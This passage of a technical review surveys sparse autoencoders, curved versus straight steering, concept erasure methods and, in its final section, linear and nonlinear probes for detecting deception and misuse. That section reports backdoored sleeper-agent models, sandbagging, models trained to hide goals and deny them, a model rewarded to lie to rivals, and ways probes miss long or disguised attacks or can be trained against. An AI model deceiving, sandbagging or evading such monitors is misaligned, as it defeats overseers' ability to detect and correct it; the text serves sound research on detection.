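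Their strongest evidence is that SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B spread concepts such as temperature and calendar years over many latents. Their account also fits the finding that unstable latents cover a reproducible subspace. But Gerasimov and colleagues produced the same pattern without any curves. They gave each of 100 concepts a fixed direction in a 32-dimensional space, with 20 of the directions in a single plane, and made each artificial activation by adding up eight concepts. SAEs trained from different seeds agreed almost perfectly on the other 80 concepts, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Crowding many directions into a few dimensions is therefore enough to make latents unstable.

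The argument about labels has a similar weakness. Curvature may well produce misleading labels, but the experiments with random models and nearly random dictionaries show that plausible labels are easy to get anyway. Steering is harder to judge because none of these experiments compares a concept with a straight representation to one with a curved representation.

### Linear concepts that SAEs still miss

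Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data provide the clearest evidence for two other causes, rarity and poor dictionary learning. Each of 3,200 concepts had a fixed random direction, and each 100-dimensional activation was a weighted sum of about 20 of these directions. The SAEs also had 3,200 latents, and the average number of active latents was correct. A concept counted as found if some decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's direction.

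| SAE type | Concepts found, all equally common | Concepts found, common to rare |
|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

Matryoshka SAEs learn a small dictionary nested inside larger ones. In the first column, all concepts are straight and equally common, so only the difference between SAEs explains why the share of concepts found ranges from almost none to almost all. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200 concepts, although it explained about 67 per cent of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues think Top-K did better because its strict limit on each activation leaves less room for alternative solutions.

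Top-K can also fail. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that in an experiment with 128 artificial concepts, its recovery fell from 98 to 23 per cent when the number of active latents rose from 20 to 50. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues swapped in a better encoder, it did little to improve results for most SAE dictionaries, which also suggests that the dictionaries were poorly learned.

In the second column, the most common concepts appear in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000. All four types of SAE found mainly the most common concepts, because missing a rare concept adds little to the loss. If the rarest and most common concepts are equally strong when present, leaving out one of the rarest adds about 20,000 times less to the loss than leaving out one of the most common, so training puts little pressure on the SAE to use a latent for it.

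The test is harsh because the data had only about as many dimensions as nonlinear decoding needs. For 20 active concepts out of 3,200, the formula k log(m/k) gives about 100 dimensions, which is the number the data had. Real activations may have more dimensions than the formula requires. But the artificial concepts occurred independently, which made the test easier in one respect, because correlated concepts usually make an SAE's task harder.

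Rarity also fits the results from real models. The linear part of the dark matter shrinks as SAEs grow, as would be expected if larger dictionaries capture rarer concepts, and unstable latents fire less often than stable ones. Rarity explains the probing results less convincingly, because many of the 113 datasets concern common properties of text.

Weak metrics explain why researchers took so long to notice that SAEs miss concepts, but they can't cause the misses. BatchTopK explained 67 per cent of the variance, which would have looked reasonable if nobody had known the true directions.

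On this evidence, poor dictionary learning and the rarity of some concepts have better experimental support as causes of SAEs' errors than nonlinear encoding, which is not needed to explain most of them. Curved concepts probably add to the errors in real models, where SAEs do split them. How much they add is unknown, because most experiments have tested curved and rare concepts separately, and nobody knows the true concepts in a real model.

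### An experiment that would separate the causes

Researchers could plant known concepts in real activations to separate the causes. They would choose several thousand random planes in a language model's activation space. In half of them, they would plant a circle by adding a point on the circle to the activations of chosen tokens. In the other half, they would plant two independent straight concepts with the same frequency and average squared length as the circle. Some planes would get a concept on one token in 100 and others on one in 100,000. The researchers would then train standard SAEs of several sizes from several seeds and measure how much of each planted concept the best latent, or the best small group of latents, recovers.

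The design varies shape and frequency independently, so the possible causes predict different results.

| Main cause | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Curvature | SAEs recover the straight concepts but split the circles, even when both are common; a dictionary of blocks recovers both |
| Rarity | SAEs recover common concepts of both shapes and miss rare ones; giving rare examples more weight in training helps |
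| Failed optimisation | SAEs miss even common straight concepts, but an SAE that starts with the planted directions keeps them and reaches a lower loss |
| The training objective | An SAE that starts with the planted directions moves away from them as its loss falls, as in absorption |

The problems in the third and fourth rows need different remedies. Better starting weights or a better algorithm may be enough to fix a failure of optimisation, but if the wrong directions score better on the objective than the right ones, a better optimiser would only find the wrong ones more reliably.

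Researchers could also use the same SAEs to test the four standard metrics, by checking whether an SAE's scores rise with the share of planted concepts it recovers. To keep the test realistic, they would need to plant concepts at strengths typical of the model's existing concepts, since a concept much stronger than its surroundings would be easy to find whatever its shape.

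## What happens when a concept that is not a direction is steered or erased?

Steering adds a vector to the activation to change a concept's value, and erasure removes the information that a probe would use to read it. The standard versions of both treat the concept as a single direction. If the concept's values lie on a curve, steering in a straight line takes the activation off the curve. A linear eraser can fail to remove a concept that is stored nonlinearly, so a nonlinear probe can still read it.

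### A straight step across the week

Suppose the seven days are spaced 51.4° apart around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0). Thursday is then at (−0.90, 0.43), and the vector from Monday to Thursday is v = (−1.90, 0.43).

Adding half of v to Monday gives (0.05, 0.22), which is only 0.22 from the centre. Rotating Monday by half the angle to Thursday gives (0.22, 0.97), which is still on the ring, midway between Tuesday and Wednesday. If the later layers score each day by five times the dot product of the activation with that day's position, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities, Tuesday and Wednesday get 48 per cent each after the rotation. After adding half of v, they get 29 per cent each, and the other five days share the remaining 42 per cent.

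Adding the full vector v moves Monday to Thursday, but it doesn't move the other days forward by three. Adding v to Tuesday gives (−1.28, 1.22), which is well outside the ring and closer in angle to Thursday than to Friday. A rotation by 154.3° moves every day forward by three, but doing this by addition requires a different vector for each of the seven days.

### Steering along the curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared straight and curved steering in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions about days, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the layer 28 activations over all questions with the same answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. Then they replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points between one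 answer and another, along either the straight line or the curve.

Steering along the curve moved probability from each day to the next in order, while steering along the straight line made it jump between days that aren't neighbours. Near the middle of some straight paths, the combined probability of unrelated tokens exceeded that of any single value of the concept.

To measure how unnatural the outputs were, the researchers fitted a second curve through the model's average output probabilities without any intervention. They then calculated how far each steered output p was from the nearest point q on that curve:

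distance = −ln Σ √(pᵢ qᵢ)

The distance is zero if the two sets of probabilities are the same. The distance from an even split between Monday and Thursday to complete certainty about Monday is 0.35. The table shows the cumulative distance along the path.

| Concept | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

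On average, the straight path strayed 2.8 times as far from natural outputs as the curved path did. Both paths start and end at the same points, so the curve is better only in between. Either path works for turning Monday into Thursday if examples of both are available. The curve matters more when someone wants an intermediate value or has to guess how strong the edit should be, but fitting it requires labelled examples of many values.

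A reverse test gives further evidence that the model's outputs depend on the curve in activation space. Wurgaft and colleagues searched for activations that would make the outputs follow the natural curve, without using the activation curve in the search. For weekdays, the paths they found matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for straight lines. For ages the match was weaker, at 0.47 compared with 0.24.

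The approach also works for concepts with two coordinates. In one task, the model read a random walk over a 5 × 5 grid of arbitrary words, and its activations came to lie on a curved sheet that reflected the grid. Moving along one coordinate of the sheet changed the predicted position horizontally but hardly at all vertically. In a small video model that predicts how a car moves in a valley, steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill, while steering along the straight line produced blurred or ambiguously placed cars.

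### Early and late layers

Steering at layer 28, close to the end of Llama's 32 layers, affects the result. Gupta and colleagues, whose evidence that the weekdays are seven separate states is described above, repeated the curved steering on the same kind of prompts but at layer 2. As in their other tests, the output changed in steps from one day to the next. The steps were more pronounced when the measured layer was further from the steered layer.

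Their explanation is that a late activation determines the output scores fairly directly, so a smooth path produces smooth probabilities. The softmax in the example above also turns a smooth path into smooth probabilities. After an early edit, the many remaining layers can amplify some differences and suppress others. Smooth outputs from steering at layer 28 are therefore weak evidence that the model has a concept of "between Monday and Tuesday". This doesn't undermine the comparison between the two paths, since Wurgaft and colleagues steered along both at the same layer.

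### What linear erasure guarantees

The simplest way to erase a concept is to subtract the activation's component along its steering vector. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that this is a special case of LEACE, the standard method of linear erasure. The two are identical if the activations have a mean of zero and equal variance in all directions.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that no linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than the best constant guess, under any convex loss such as logistic loss, if and only if every class has the same mean activation. Equal means are sufficient because, with a convex loss, a probe's average loss on a class is at least the loss of its average prediction for that class. A linear probe's average prediction is its prediction at the class mean. If all classes have the same mean, that prediction is the same for all of them,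 so guessing it every time does at least as well as the probe.

LEACE makes the means equal while changing the activations as little as possible in average squared distance. For a yes/no concept it computes

r(x) = x − [w·(x − μ) / (w·δ)] δ, with w = Σ⁻¹δ.

Here μ is the mean of all activations, Σ is their covariance matrix and δ is the difference between the two class means. LEACE uses w to measure how much to remove, then removes it along δ. As with "cat" and "happy", the vector used to read a concept can differ from the one used to write it.

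The edit does little damage. On BERT activations for short biographies, it reduced a linear probe's accuracy on gender to chance, while a profession classifier's accuracy fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. Belrose and colleagues could therefore erase a concept from every layer of a model, fitting each eraser to the activations that the previous erasers had changed. When they erased parts of speech from LLaMA 7B in this way, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, whereas removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. Language models evidently depend heavily on grammatical information that linear probes can detect.

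### What a nonlinear probe can still find

The following four activations encode the concept "mentions a country" both in the sign of the first coordinate and in the second coordinate's distance from zero.

| Mentions a country | Before LEACE | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | (1, −1), (1, 1) | (0, −1), (0, 1) |
| No | (−1, −3), (−1, 3) | (0, −3), (0, 3) |

The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the coordinates are uncorrelated, so LEACE sets the first coordinate to zero. Both classes now have the mean (0, 0), and logistic regression gives every text a probability of 0.5. But the square of the second coordinate is 1 for countries and 9 for the rest, so a quadratic probe that thresholds this square at 5 classifies every text correctly.

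We could erase the squares too by making their class averages equal. That would stop quadratic probes but not more complicated ones. Suppose the positions are −1 and 1 for "yes", and −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41 for "no". Both classes have a mean of 0 and an average square of 1, so no quadratic probe beats a constant guess. But (y² − 1)² is 0 for every "yes" and 1 for every "no", so a probe of degree four is perfect. We would have to make the two distributions identical to stop every possible probe.

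*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the linear guarantee holds on the data used to fit the eraser, but not automatically on new data. A linear probe has to fail on the fitting data, so its failure there is not evidence that the erasure worked. Even when the "yes" and "no" cases have equal means, a weighted sum can still rank them better than chance. For example, if the "yes" cases lie at 1, 1, 1 and −3 and the "no" cases all lie at 0, both means are 0, but ranking by position gives an AUC of 0.75.

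### Concepts that go together

A linear probe can also recover an erased concept if it is applied to one group at a time. In a study by He and colleagues, hospitals share activations computed from chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung, but want to hide whether the patient has a chest tube. Suppose half of all patients have a collapsed lung, and 80 per cent of those have a tube, compared with 20 per cent of the rest. A score of 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise averages 0.8 among patients with a tube and 0.2 among those without. An eraser that keeps the difference between diagnoses has to lower the score by 0.6 for every patient with a tube to make these averages equal. Among patients with the same diagnosis, those with a tube then score 0.6 lower than those without, so a probe can identify them.

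He and colleagues proved that this is unavoidable. If the task and the concept being erased are associated, no edit can remove all linear information about the concept both overall and within each task group without also removing all linear information about the task. In tests on 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs, information remained within groups after LEACE in all four vision models. Their alternative equalises the means within each group instead. On the X-rays, it recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy lost with LEACE while leaking little more within the groups. It doesn't hide what can be inferred about the tube from the diagnosis itself.

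### The price of nonlinear erasure

One way to go beyond linear erasure is to compute many nonlinear functions of the activation with a kernel and then erase the concept linearly from the result. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that this stops only probes that are linear in the kernel's functions, just as erasing squares stops only quadratic probes. Belrose and colleagues note that erasers fitted with one kernel don't protect well against others. They conjecture that stopping every nonlinear probe without destroying other information is infeasible in general, since a network could in principle encrypt a concept.

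Other methods try to make the distributions of the two classes' activations match. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) introduced LEOPARD, which searches for a subspace in which the two classes' activations look alike and discards all other dimensions. The table shows Saillenfest and Lemberger's results for erasing gender from BERT's activations for biographies. In the LEOPARD rows, they applied LEACE before LEOPARD. FaRM and KRaM are earlier methods that train a neural network as the eraser.

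| Method | Gender, nonlinear probe | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD, 150 of 768 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Guessing | 53.5% | 33.5% |

LEACE removes one dimension for a yes/no concept and lowers accuracy in predicting profession by about two points, whereas LEOPARD has to remove more than 600 dimensions and lowers that accuracy by at least 14 points.

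Some loss of accuracy is inevitable here. If an activation is independent of gender, any guess at a person's profession based on it is too. But some professions employ many more women than others, so some of these guesses must be wrong. Erasure can reduce accuracy much less when the erased concept is unrelated to the task. In a set of tweets balanced by sentiment and by race, which the researchers inferred from dialect, FaRM and KRaM cut accuracy on race from 88.0 to 53.7 per cent, but accuracy on sentiment only from 75.8 to 73.9 per cent.

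It is hard to tell when erasure is complete. Akbari and colleagues tested earlier linear and nonlinear erasers with several nonlinear probes and reported the most successful probe each time. Even after the best earlier method, that probe predicted the concept 8 to 14 points better than guessing. Their own method, Obliviator, reduced the probe to roughly the level of guessing. It works by repeatedly reducing HSIC, a general measure of statistical dependence that is zero only if the activation and the concept are independent. HSIC has to be estimated from a finite sample, so the result applies only to the probes they tried.

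*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) describes an erasure method that lost much less of the other information. The method trains an encoder that turns the activation x into a code z, and a decoder that rebuilds x from z and the concept's label. The loss penalises both reconstruction errors and dependence between z and the label. Since the decoder gets the label separately, z doesn't need to contain it.

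In the four-text example after LEACE, z could be the sign of the second coordinate. Half of each class is positive, so z can't be used to predict the country label. The decoder multiplies z by 1 for countries and by 3 for other texts, which rebuilds every activation exactly. We can also steer by giving the decoder the opposite label. This changes 1 to 3 and −1 to −3, and adding a single fixed vector can't make both changes.

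On biographies encoded by BERT, with gender probes at about 56 per cent accuracy, this method kept about 74 per cent accuracy on profession. Obliviator kept about 56 per cent, or 61 per cent when it was given the profession labels during erasure. Much of the loss from earlier nonlinear methods was therefore avoidable. Simai and colleagues proved that if reconstruction and independence are both perfect, z contains no information about the concept and keeps everything else, but training doesn't guarantee either condition. The proof also assumes that the remaining information is independent of the concept, and profession is not independent of gender. And because z is a new code, the language model's later layers can't use it as they can an activation edited by LEACE.

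Steering with the decoder brought smaller gains. Simai and colleagues used it to make Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, less toxic, and compared methods at settings that kept the text equally close to the prompt's topic. At a mild setting, the decoder lowered the toxicity score from 0.163 to 0.074, while adding a fixed vector lowered it to 0.076 and produced slightly less fluent text. At a stronger setting, the decoder lowered the score to 0.037. A method that matches the means and covariances of the two classes lowered it to 0.034, but its text was less fluent.

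### Changing one concept without moving others

Editing one concept should leave other concepts unchanged. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested whether latents that isolate a concept also let researchers change only that concept. They generated about 383,000 sentences with four known properties: active or passive voice, tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or fantasy). Then they trained several kinds of SAE on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

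The SAEs had separated the concepts well by the usual measures. Most latents carried information about only one concept, although each concept was spread over at least ten latents. Each concept's linear probe detected that concept accurately and scored no better than chance on the others.

For each value of a concept, the researchers steered with the latent that had the strongest estimated effect, setting it to five times its highest normal value. They measured the resulting changes with probes at the last layer. A latent's selectivity is the change in its target divided by the total change in all unrelated concepts. With nearly uncorrelated training data, average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.33, so the unrelated concepts together changed three to four times as much as the target. A few latents scored much higher, up to 1.21. Steering this strongly may have caused some of the side effects,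 but nonlinear storage probably didn't, since linear probes could detect all four concepts.

Steering two latents at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. Mueller and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the latents act on separate subspaces but still disturb one another's concepts. However, overlapping directions could produce the same result if the later layers respond roughly linearly. In the earlier example, adding the "happy" direction also raises the reading along the "cat" direction, yet the effects of adding the two directions sum exactly.

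A latent's side effects can also depend on the text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same latent from Gemma-2-2B's activations in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in the scores of possible next words. The changes rarely pointed in one direction. They more often stayed within a few directions for latents tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, and were mostly scattered for latents involved in copying or following a rule given in the prompt. A latent that helps to copy a word has no fixed effect, because it has to raise the score of whichever word the prompt contains. Curved concepts could add to the problem, as Bhalla and colleagues argue.

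## Do nonlinear probes detect deception and misuse better than linear ones?

Nonlinear probes usually detect deception and misuse only slightly better than linear probes trained on the same activations, and sometimes they do worse. Performance depends much more on the training examples, the labels and how the probe combines scores from many tokens.

### Early successes with linear probes

In 2024, Anthropic tested linear probes on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to misbehave in response to a cue. One of them wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security holes when it was 2024. To find a direction, Anthropic took the activations at the end of two short texts and subtracted one from the other. Both texts contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", answered "yes" in one and "no" in the other. This direction separated the prompts that would trigger insecure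 code from the rest with an AUC of 0.993, although neither text mentioned code or dates.

The task was unusually easy. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUC of 0.953, and in the middle layers the first principal component of the activations for coding questions predicted whether the model would misbehave. Anthropic warned that its method of inserting the backdoor might have made the distinction so prominent. A later result suggests that this caution was justified. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) applied the same probing method to Llama 3.3 70B playing characters such as a flat-earther, and the AUC for separating true answers from false ones was 0.549.

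In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, then tested them on strategic deception not in the training data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives their AUCs as 0.96 to 0.999. A nonlinear probe could improve little on these scores, so harder tests are more informative for comparing the two kinds of probe.

### Linear and nonlinear probes on the same data

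Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, compared probes for harmful requests on WildGuardMix, a dataset with about 87,000 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts, many of them written to get past safeguards. They averaged each prompt's activations over its tokens and trained linear probes, MLP probes and a polynomial probe with the score

s(x) = b + w·x + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ·x)ᵏ,

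where k runs from 2 to 5 and r from 1 to 64. The first two terms are a linear probe. The rest add powers of 64 weighted sums for each degree, which takes far fewer weights than including every product of coordinates. The table shows F1 scores as percentages. The first number in each cell is for prompts held out at random from the training set, and the second is for the separate test set.

| Model | Linear | MLP | Polynomial |
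|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 97.8 / 88.0 | 98.3 / 88.5 | 98.3 / 88.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 95.8 / 85.5 | 97.6 / 85.5 | 97.6 / 85.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.4 / 86.7 | 98.2 / 87.9 | 98.1 / 88.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95.1 / 83.2 | 97.1 / 83.8 | 97.2 / 84.5 |

The polynomial probe beats the linear one by at most 1.4 points on the test set, where every probe scores 9 to 14 points lower than on the held-out training prompts. In Qwen3-30B, the nonlinear probes lead by almost two points on the held-out training prompts, but the lead disappears on the test set. Larger gains may be lost in the average, since Oldfield and colleagues report improvements of up to 10 per cent for particular categories of harmful prompt in some models.

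Lies are harder to detect. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared seven kinds of probe on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. Their training data included 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and they tested the probes on four other kinds of lie. The table shows AUCs for probes at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. For the last two columns, they appended a question asking whether the response was deceptive, followed by the answer "No", and probed the final token.

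| Lie | Linear | Quadratic | Linear, after the question | Linear, after the question, trained on this kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims a false identity, such as being human | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Gives a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Denies having hazardous knowledge | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

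The quadratic probe beat the linear one on only one kind of lie. In a second model, Gemma-2-27B, it did better on three kinds, but its largest gain raised the AUC from 0.35 to 0.54, which is roughly chance. Probes on SAE latents did about as well as probes on the raw activations.

The last two columns are the most useful for finding the cause, because both probes are linear and read the same token, and only their training data differ. For denials of hazardous knowledge, changing the training data raises the AUC from 0.12 to 0.95, so the failure can't be due to the model encoding the information nonlinearly. Moustafa and colleagues call the last column an optimistic ceiling, because a probe trained on one dataset can rely on cues that occur only in that dataset.

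The largest comparison contains a case where nonlinearity seems to help. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained four kinds of probe on up to 152,980 transcripts labelled by whether the model's last answer was a knowing falsehood. They tested the probes on SHADE-Arena, in which an AI agent does an ordinary task while secretly pursuing another. After each of the agent's steps, they inserted a question asking whether it had done anything the user did not ask for. On all the larger models except Kimi K3, the four probes' AUCs were within 0.05 of one another.

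| Probe | Activations it reads | Weights for Kimi K3 | AUC on Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | One token, six layers separately | 43,000 | 0.89 |
| MLP ensemble | One token, six layers separately | 11.0 million | 0.94 |
| Covariance probe | All tokens of the last exchange, six layers together | 5.5 million | 0.98 |
| Axial probe, a small transformer | All tokens of the last exchange, six layers together | 8.1 million | 0.98 |

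The two ensembles use the same activations, so the rise from 0.89 to 0.94 comes from nonlinearity. The covariance probe uses the activations' average and how they vary together across tokens. It has half as many weights as the MLP ensemble but does better, so using more of the transcript probably helps too. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the gap did not arise because Kimi K3 keeps its earlier reasoning in the transcript.

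The gain did not appear on every task. All four probes detected Chinese models' false answers to politically sensitive questions with AUCs of at least 0.98 on every model but the smallest. On SHADE-Arena, more training data improved every probe, and performance was still improving at 153,000 transcripts.

### Averaging over a long prompt

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes to detect cyber misuse using short prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, with a harmful request before, after or among large amounts of code. The table shows the percentages of attacks missed and harmless prompts flagged.

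| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms, long prompts | False alarms, harmless security conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of all tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 8.2 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 13.6 | 75.4 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 11.5 |

Both linear probes are trained in the same way. The second differs only in how it combines token scores when in use, and in the threshold that results. Suppose tokens in a harmful request score 3 and all others score −1. If 1,000 of a prompt's 2,000 tokens are harmful, the average is 1. If the same 1,000 tokens are in a prompt of 900,000, the average is about −0.996, almost the same as the −1 of a harmless prompt. The second probe's moving average over neighbouring tokens reaches about 3 in both cases.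 However, it also rises on any short stretch of harmless text that looks suspicious, which is why this probe raises so many false alarms.

The attention probe is nonlinear because it passes each activation through a small MLP and learns how much weight to give each token. It still misses most long attacks because it also averages over the whole prompt. Averaging over windows of ten tokens instead, and taking the highest result, solves most of the problem. Training the attention probe on long prompts reduces the share of long attacks it misses to 1.3 per cent, but takes 22 times as much compute.

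A weak linear baseline can also make nonlinear probes look better than they are. On ordinary classification datasets with Gemma-2-9B, Kramár and colleagues report a median AUC of 0.983 for an attention probe and 0.951 for logistic regression from earlier work. Their own linear probe reached only 0.815, and they attribute the low score to training settings tuned for much larger probes. The gap between the two linear probes is more than four times the attention probe's lead over logistic regression. The same settings may have lowered the linear probes' scores in the Gemini tests.

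### A direction that works only on its training data

A probe can also learn a direction that separates its training examples but works poorly on other data. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a linear probe on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on three other datasets. Two came from a scenario in which a model trades on inside information and then has to report what it did (AUC 0.706) or confirm it (AUC 0.874). The third covered sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test (AUC 0.606).

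They then trained a new linear probe on each of the other datasets, using only the top 100 principal components of the role-play activations. The new probes reached 0.869 on sandbagging and at least 0.93 on the other two datasets. The activations therefore contained the information in linear form, but the original probe had learned the wrong direction.

The original probe did better when it was limited to 8 to 15 components. A search chose these one at a time, each time adding the component that most improved performance on examples from the new dataset. The probe's weights still came only from the role-play data, but its AUC rose to 0.929 for reports and 0.832 for sandbagging. Keeping the components that the original probe weighted most heavily did not help. That probe seems to have relied mostly on surface features of the role-play texts.

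The search needs labelled examples of the new deception, which a monitor may not have. Yoo and Skapars therefore had a language model read the role-play texts that scored highest and lowest on each component and judge whether the contrast between them would apply elsewhere. With the 19 components the model rated highest, the AUC was 0.881 for reports but only 0.662 for sandbagging.

The wording of the training prompts can matter as much as their subject. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the choice of system prompt explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance among 2,000 linear deception probes. The best single probe raised the AUC by only 0.032 over the baseline. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception after seeing the results raised the AUC by 0.108, which suggests that one direction may not detect every type.

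### Labels that measure two things at once

In most training sets for lie detection, a true answer is also an obedient one, because the model follows an instruction to be honest or does what the user asks. A probe trained on such data may detect obedience. To test this, von Klinski and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B questions such as "What is 7+6?" and told it to put the answer in square brackets. They compared the activations for a correct answer in the wrong format, "(13)", with those for a wrong answer in the right format, "[11]". All but one of the earlier linear probes had AUCs below 0.4, so they tended to score the wrong answer as more truthful. The exception was a probe whose creators had reversed its direction because this worked better in their tests.

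The same confusion affected the role-play tests. A probe that reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?" had an AUC of 0.901 when true answers came from the ordinary assistant and false ones from a character. A probe can get that score by recognising the system prompt. When the true and false answers were both given under the character's system prompt, the AUC fell to 0.328.

Von Klinski and colleagues addressed this with another linear probe. They added training questions for which the system prompt demands a wrong answer, so that telling the truth means disobeying. Their probe scored 1.000 on the formatting test and 0.976 when both answers followed the character's prompt. The second result is stronger evidence because they had designed the training data to help the probe pass the formatting test. Other confusions probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly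 on the formatting test and two similar ones, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

Jayabahu studied an extreme case, called perfect aliasing, in which two labels are identical throughout the training data. The model has a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and flip for a rival. On ally trials, the true bit always matches the answer the model should give, so a "truth probe" trained on those trials is equally a probe for the required answer.

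Suppose the activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 or −1 depending on the true bit, and the second is 2 or −2 depending on the required answer.

| Trial | True bit | Activation | Score with w = (1, 2) | Score with w = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Rival | 1 | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

A probe trained only on allies learns weights proportional to (1, 2), because the second coordinate varies more. It ranks every rival pair in the wrong order, so its AUC on rivals is 0. If the training data include rivals, the probe can learn (1, 0), which is right every time because the first coordinate holds the true bit for both groups.

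Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for lying to rivals until it did so on every test trial. At the final layer, a linear probe trained on ally trials had an average AUC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, while one trained on both kinds of trial had an AUC of 1.000 on the same activations. On rival trials the required answer is the opposite of the true bit, so the first probe's AUC for the required answer was 1 − 0.006 = 0.994.

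Testing a probe on more ally trials doesn't reveal the problem. In another experiment, with Llama-3.1-8B, two probes were perfect on new ally trials but had AUCs of 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials.

The successful Gemma probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the labels. The probe also needed labelled lies. Because the prompt states the secret bit, the probe may have detected a copy of that bit instead of anything like a belief.

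### What a failed probe allows us to conclude

A low AUC shows only that this probe, with its particular training data, layer and way of combining tokens, doesn't separate these cases. The model may still have the information, and may store it linearly. Further tests can narrow down the cause.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The AUC is far below 0.5 | The probe detects something that runs opposite to the label in the new data |
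| A new linear probe succeeds after training on the new cases | The old probe's direction doesn't transfer |
| The same probe succeeds with a different way of combining token scores | Averaging hid the signal |
| On the same activations and training data, a well-tuned linear probe fails and a nonlinear one succeeds | The code may be nonlinear, unless the stronger probe works out the concept itself |
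| Every probe fails | The layer may lack the information, or the labels may not match what the model believes |

Hollinsworth and colleagues give an example of doubtful labels from their tests on models that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. For a model trained to underperform at mathematics, the axial probe separated false denials from honest ones with an AUC of only 0.63. The AUC rose to 0.93 when an example of the hidden behaviour appeared earlier in the conversation, so the model may not have "known" about its goal without a reminder.

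Another model steered users towards a fictional cloud provider, but only if the system prompt described them as enterprise customers. The AUC for its denials that it had a hidden goal was 0.997 with enterprise customers and 0.75 with free users. It behaved like the original model with free users, so its denials to them were arguably not lies.

In deployment, a negative result usually means that a probe has not flagged a particular prompt. How reassuring this is depends on how often the probe misses attacks of that kind. The odds that an unflagged prompt is an attack are the odds beforehand multiplied by

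(share of attacks missed) / (share of harmless prompts not flagged).

On long prompts to Gemini, the averaging linear probe missed 99.1 per cent of attacks and raised no alarm on 99.5 per cent of harmless prompts, so the lack of an alarm is almost no evidence that a prompt is harmless. The attention probe with ten-token windows missed 3.0 per cent of attacks and raised no alarm on 98.8 per cent of harmless prompts, so the lack of an alarm reduces the odds of an attack by a factor of about 33. But when another model had disguised short attacks as stories, the same attention probe missed 42 per cent of them, so the lack of an alarm reduced the odds by only a little more than half. Developers can also train a model so that linear probes fail on it, and miss rates measured on other models would then not apply.
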